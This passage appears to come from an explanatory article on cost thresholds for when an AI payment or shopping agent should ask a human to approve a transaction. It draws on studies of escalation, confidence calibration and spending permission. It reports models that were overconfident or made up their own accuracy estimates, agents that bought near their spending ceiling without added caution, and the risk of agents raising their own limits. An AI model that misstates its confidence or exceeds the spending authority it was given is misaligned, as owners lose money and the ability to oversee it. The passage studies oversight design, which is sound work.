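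If the agent makes a mistake in only 0.1% of transactions, the threshold rises to about $16,700. An owner who doesn't know whether *p* is 1% or 0.1% could therefore set the threshold ten times too high or too low.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this reasoning to checking AI answers and credits the underlying cost-loss model to work from 1977 onwards. Meteorologists use the model to decide, for example, when a farmer should pay to protect a crop from frost.

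### The cost of a review

The $5 figure suits a company that checks an invoice against a contract, but a glance at a phone costs much less. Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions while spending about eight seconds on each decision, or 7 cents of time at $30 an hour. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about $22. If the owner also loses two minutes of concentration to the interruption, the threshold is about $360.

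The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewer is. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds to this cost the delay that each review causes to other work, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. If a bookkeeper's backlog doubles the cost of a review to $10, the bookkeeper should review only payments above about $3,330.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when there is time for only a few reviews, it is best to choose those with the largest expected saving. These aren't always reviews of the largest transactions. In the running example, reviewing a $3,000 hotel booking with a 5% cancellation fee saves an average of 90 cents, while reviewing a $1,500 nonrefundable flight saves an average of $9.

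One person may also have to answer several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a manager whose purchasing agents can search old records for a missing detail, ask the manager, or carry on with other parts of the task. They prove that scoring each agent's question separately doesn't always give the best order for answering the questions. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three simpler rules in 864 simulated cases. They assume that the manager's answers are always correct.

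They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early. A travel-booking agent that needs to confirm a date can compare airlines while it waits for the reply, so it loses less time than if it asked just before payment.

Very small payments aren't worth reviewing individually. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, found that the median payment was $0.007 in data on agents' payments for online services, so a $1 review would cost 143 times as much as the payment. In their simulation, screening payments and reviewing the suspicious ones cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. They conclude that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each payment.

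The formula also applies to a running total. If a review costs $1 and the other numbers stay the same, reviewing payments is worth the cost once the unreviewed ones total about $330, or nearly 48,000 payments of $0.007. This works only if the reviewer can spot a problem in the whole batch, such as the same supplier charging twice every time.

### When waiting costs too much

So far the formula has ignored the cost of waiting for an answer. If waiting costs a fraction *w* of the amount, a review pays when

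*A* > *c* ÷ (*p* × *d* × *k* − *w*)

In the running example, *p* × *d* × *k* is 0.3%. A delay cost of 0.1% raises the threshold from $1,670 to $2,500, and 0.2% raises it to $5,000. If the delay costs 0.3% or more, a review isn't worthwhile at any transaction size, because the delay costs at least as much per dollar as the review saves.

Fast trading relies on limits instead of approvals because limits cause almost no delay. For a long-term investor, a ten-minute wait costs close to nothing on average, so a $10,000 order can justify a review for that investor but not for a fast trader.

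### Losses that are irreversible, fixed or steep

The fraction lost depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the transaction. The table keeps the $5 review, the 1% error rate and the 60% catch rate, and ignores delay:

| Mistaken transaction | Fraction of the amount lost | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| Instant payment to a stranger who keeps it | 100% | $833 |
| Ticket with a half refund | 50% | $1,670 |
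| Goods the shop takes back for a 15% fee | 15% | $5,560 |
| Heavily traded share, sold again within an hour | 0.2% | $417,000 |

The highest threshold is 500 times the lowest, so a single dollar threshold for all of an agent's transactions would be far too low for some or far too high for others.

Some losses don't depend on the transaction amount. At these rates, a review is worth its cost whenever a mistake would do more than $833 of harm in total ($5 ÷ 0.006). If missing a friend's wedding would be worse for a traveller than losing $833, the agent should confirm the date even for a $60 train ticket. An amount threshold can't identify such cases, so the owner has to tell the agent that the trip matters.

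The cost of market impact grows faster than the size of the order. For the heavily traded share in the earlier example, with a daily volume of $1 billion, the impact cost reaches $833 at an order of about $1.2 million. For the small company, with a daily volume of $500,000, it reaches $833 at about $52,000. Because the cost grows faster than the order, the threshold is also less sensitive to the agent's error rate. If *p* falls to a tenth of its old value, the threshold rises to only 4.6 times its old level.

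The owner's wealth changes the threshold only slightly. Under logarithmic utility, the threshold for someone with $10,000 falls from $1,670 to about $1,600, because losing half of $1,600 would still take only a small part of their money. Mistakes on payments that could take most of their money do much more harm than the dollar loss suggests, but those payments are already above the simple formula's threshold.

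The case for asking is stronger when one mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors carry over into its later actions. If the expected harm from one unreviewed action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it, the simple rule is to review nothing. When errors carry over, the best policy in the model's example is to review 92% of actions. The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate. The San Diego trip shows how errors can spread, since the family could lose its hotel and return seats because of one wrong flight.

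The error rate also varies between transactions. If an agent sometimes multiplies amounts by 100, half of an owner's unusually large orders might be wrong. With *p* at 50%, the threshold falls to about $33. An agent should therefore ask about an amount far above normal for that owner or payee, even if it is below the usual threshold.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers also reject good transactions. Yan's participants blocked 6% of the actions that the user needed. If each wrongful rejection costs $10 to fix, the threshold rises only from $1,670 to about $1,860. But the cost may grow with the amount, for example because the fare rises while the agent rebooks. If a wrongful rejection costs 2% of the amount, the threshold is about $2,760. If it costs slightly more than 5%, reviews lose money at every transaction size.

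It also matters whether the reviewer can only block a payment or can change it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads invoices and statements: send an item to a person only if the chance that it is correct is below

1 − *r* − *c* ÷ *L*

where *r* is the chance of an error remaining after the review and *L* is the loss from an error. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a threshold of the same form for a small AI model that can hand its task to a stronger one.

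Suppose a reviewer retypes payment details and makes a mistake in 2% of payments. An agent that is right 99% of the time should never ask this person, however large the payment, because the review would add more errors than it removed. A reviewer who can only approve or reject can't create a mistaken payment. If that person catches 60% of the agent's mistakes, *r* is 0.4%, and the rule gives the same $833 loss as before. So it is safer for the reviewer to reject a wrong payment and have the agent prepare a new one than to correct it by hand.

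### Can the agent judge when to ask?

A fixed threshold treats every $2,000 payment the same, although the agent may have good reason to doubt some of them. Ideally, the agent would estimate its chance of being wrong for each payment and hand the decision to a person when the risk was too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule for this. If a review costs *c* and a mistake costs *L*, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − confidence) × *L*. The agent should therefore escalate when its confidence is below

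1 − *c* ÷ *L*

This assumes that the person always decides correctly and that the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the agent is right in 90% of cases where it is 90% confident.

Researchers tested eight language models on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. For each case, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. The model made its own prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

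Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the models differed greatly in their thresholds, meaning the accuracy at which they escalated half the time. The table lists these thresholds, and its last column gives the size of mistake for which each would be right if a review costs $5.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Mistake it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
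| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the trend line fitted to the model's choices stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. An owner who switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could get an agent that asked far less often, without changing any setting. These aren't the newest or strongest models, and an owner would have to test current ones to find out whether they behave differently.

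The models' confidence also often failed to match their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated when it wasn't given the accuracy statement. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average confidence, 80%, was close to its average accuracy, 78%, but only because overconfidence on some types of case offset underconfidence on others. It was underconfident by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overconfident by as much as 27 on some comments.

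### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling a model what mistakes cost helps more when the model also uses extended reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% sure of its answer. Qwen3.5-9B initially chose correctly between answering and escalating 62% of the time. This rose to 64% with the cost statement, stayed at 62% with extended reasoning, and rose to 79% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the cost statement, 73% with extended reasoning, and 87% with both.

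Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. Qwen3.5-9B was trained to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which weren't in its training.

However, the training taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the accuracy statement, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When mistakes cost four times as much as escalating, the share fell to 48–68%. Testing without the statement is more realistic, because an agent booking a flight isn't normally told how likely it is to have the right weekend.

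It may be better for the model to estimate only the probability that it is right, without seeing the costs of errors, and for ordinary code to apply those costs. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers estimated the chance that a change was correct. The estimates they gave when the prompt described errors as expensive led to worse decisions than those they gave when both kinds of error cost the same. But even the better estimates weren't much use when errors cost ten times as much, because the resulting policy accepted at most 2.25% of the changes.

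A separate predictor can also replace the model's own estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict when a language model would make a mistake in content moderation. The predictor used the probabilities behind the language model's answer as well as its stated confidence, and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures. A payment company could train a similar one, but it would need many examples of mistaken payments.

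### Why large payments need more confidence than anyone can measure

If a review costs $5 and a mistake would cost $50,000, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.99% confident (1 − 5 ÷ 50,000). For a $500 mistake, it would need to be at least 99% confident. Each tenfold increase in the loss divides the acceptable chance of a mistake by ten.

No calibration method can be trusted at very low error rates without a huge amount of data. According to the formula in the document-recognition paper, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 correct cases in a row. The same formula gives 29,956 for 0.01%. The cases must also be independent, so thousands of invoices from one supplier would count for much less. By the time a company had collected 30,000 comparable large payments, it would probably have changed the model.

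Small errors in an agent's confidence are expensive when payments are large. If an agent is 99.99% confident but right only 99.9% of the time, the expected loss on that payment is $50, not the $5 its confidence implies. Shaikh proves a related result, that the extra cost of a poor escalation policy depends on how well calibrated the agent's confidence is, and argues that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule.

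The safest rule is for the agent to ask a person whenever the amount is above the threshold or the agent is unsure. An agent that is only 80% sure of the date should ask, even about a cheap ticket. A person should review a large payment even when the agent is confident.

### How shopping agents respond to price

Shopping experiments suggest that agents respect a stated spending limit but, on their own, don't become much more careful as the price rises towards it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models a spending ceiling and an otherwise suitable item. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models went ahead 91–99% of the time whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the ceiling. At 120% they almost never did. A typical agent with a $2,000 ceiling would therefore treat a $1,800 purchase much like a $240 one.

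The AI agents' caution about irreversible purchases depended on how their instructions were worded. Under the most cautious instruction, they held back on 92% of final-sale clothing purchases and 81% of nonrefundable hotel bookings. Under the most permissive one, these figures fell to 17% and 10%.

People were more careful. Fifteen volunteers, two of whom co-wrote the study, imagined themselves as the customer and chose how far the agent could go. Even when the item was a good match, returnable, in stock and normally priced, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. They also disagreed a lot. A simple model trained on 30–40 of a person's own choices predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 79%, better than any combination of AI model and instructions, but training on choices about clothes didn't help it predict choices about hotels.

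Shimizu and colleagues also had a second AI model check, before any purchase, whether the product information answered the customer's main concern. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, while asking about a quarter as many questions as a system that asks every time. The test cases clearly stated what evidence was missing, so the task would be harder on real shopping sites.

### Tiers, universal approval and compensation

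The most common proposal is to sort transactions into tiers. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, suggests four tiers for banks, based on amount, reversibility and risk. The agent acts alone on small reversible transactions, and a person checks intermediate ones afterwards. A person approves larger ones in advance, and some transactions are off limits to the agent. The scheme fits the formula well, since reversibility largely determines *k*, but Goujon leaves the threshold amounts for future work.

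Other published thresholds do include a number but don't explain it. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) requires approval for supermarket supply orders above $10,000 because high-value orders are risky. With the $5 review and the other figures above, $10,000 would be the right threshold for an agent that gets one order in 600 wrong, but the paper reports no such error rate. Another of its rules requires a person to confirm every purchase order because orders are irreversible, so the $10,000 threshold appears to make no difference.

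Some frameworks leave out the amount. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on 12 kinds of risk, and one high score, such as the score for full authority to carry out transactions, puts an agent in the top tier. An agent with a $50 gift card is therefore in the same tier as one with access to a company's bank account. This may help a company decide which agents need a kill switch, but an agent can't use it to decide which payments to ask about.

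Approving every transaction is simpler, and many customers seem to want it. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete the purchase. Approving every purchase is reasonable for a household that makes a few a week and can check each one in seconds. It becomes wasteful when reviews take longer or payments are small and frequent.

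Liu and colleagues cite a broader argument from Mitchell and colleagues, who say nobody should develop **fully autonomous agents** because the risks to people grow as people give up control. The threshold formula doesn't address this argument because it includes only the owner's financial loss. *L* should also include harm to bystanders, though an owner has little reason to count it. But an agent that can spend at most $200 a week from a separate account isn't fully autonomous in this sense, even if nobody approves its purchases. The argument is much stronger against agents that can raise their own limits.

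The Agentic Risk Standard is based on compensation in place of review. Compensation spreads a loss but doesn't prevent it, so on average it costs more than the losses it covers. For a $10,000 payment with a 1% chance of an error that loses half the amount, the expected loss is $50. A $5 review cuts that to $20, for a total of $25. Insurance priced at 60% above the expected loss would cost $80 without the review, or $32 on top of the review. Review is therefore the better first step where there is time for it, and insurance suits the remaining risk if the owner couldn't afford the loss. Where waiting is too expensive, limits and compensation may be the only options.

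If an owner never wants the agent to buy a certain product, such as travel insurance, blocking the purchase outright is better than asking the owner to approve it, because participants in Yan's study often approved actions they hadn't requested.

### Three designs for one payment agent

Suppose a small company's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month. Of these, 900 are for $100, 90 are for $2,000 and 10 are for $20,000, which adds up to $470,000. As before, the agent makes a mistake in 1% of payments, each mistake loses half the amount, a review costs $5 and the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes. One payment in 10,000 also goes out at 100 times the right amount, and the company recovers half of the excess.

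The company considers three designs, all with a hard block on payments above $25,000:

- Limits only: the agent makes every payment below the block alone.
- Approve everything: a person reviews all 1,000 payments.
- Ask above $1,670: a person reviews the 100 larger payments, and any small one that the agent inflates past the threshold.

| Average monthly cost | Limits only | Approve everything | Ask above $1,670 |
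|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Ordinary mistakes | $2,350 | $940 | $1,210 |
| Payments 100 times too large | $446 | $178 | $178 |
| Total | $2,796 | $6,118 | $1,888 |

Having a person approve every transaction prevents the most mistakes but costs more than twice as much as using limits alone, because 900 of the reviews cost $5 each and save only 30 cents each. Asking a person only above the threshold keeps most of the protection with a tenth of the reviews. The hard block matters in all three designs because it stops a $20,000 invoice from going out as $2 million.

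The ranking depends on the cost of a review. If a person could check an invoice equally well for 25 cents, having a person approve every invoice would cost $1,368 a month, and asking only above $1,670 would cost $1,413. At that price the best threshold would be about $83, which is below the smallest invoice.

The right threshold also depends on the agent. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of ordinary mistakes to 0.1% but inflates payments as often as before. Limits alone would then cost $681 a month, while also asking a person about payments above $1,670 would cost $799, so the old threshold would not be worth keeping. Raising it to $16,700 would bring the total down to $671, but a $100 invoice paid as $10,000 would then go through without review.

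The company could fix this by also having the agent's software flag any payment more than ten times the supplier's usual amount. The total would fall to about $403, plus $5 for each correct payment that the rule flagged.
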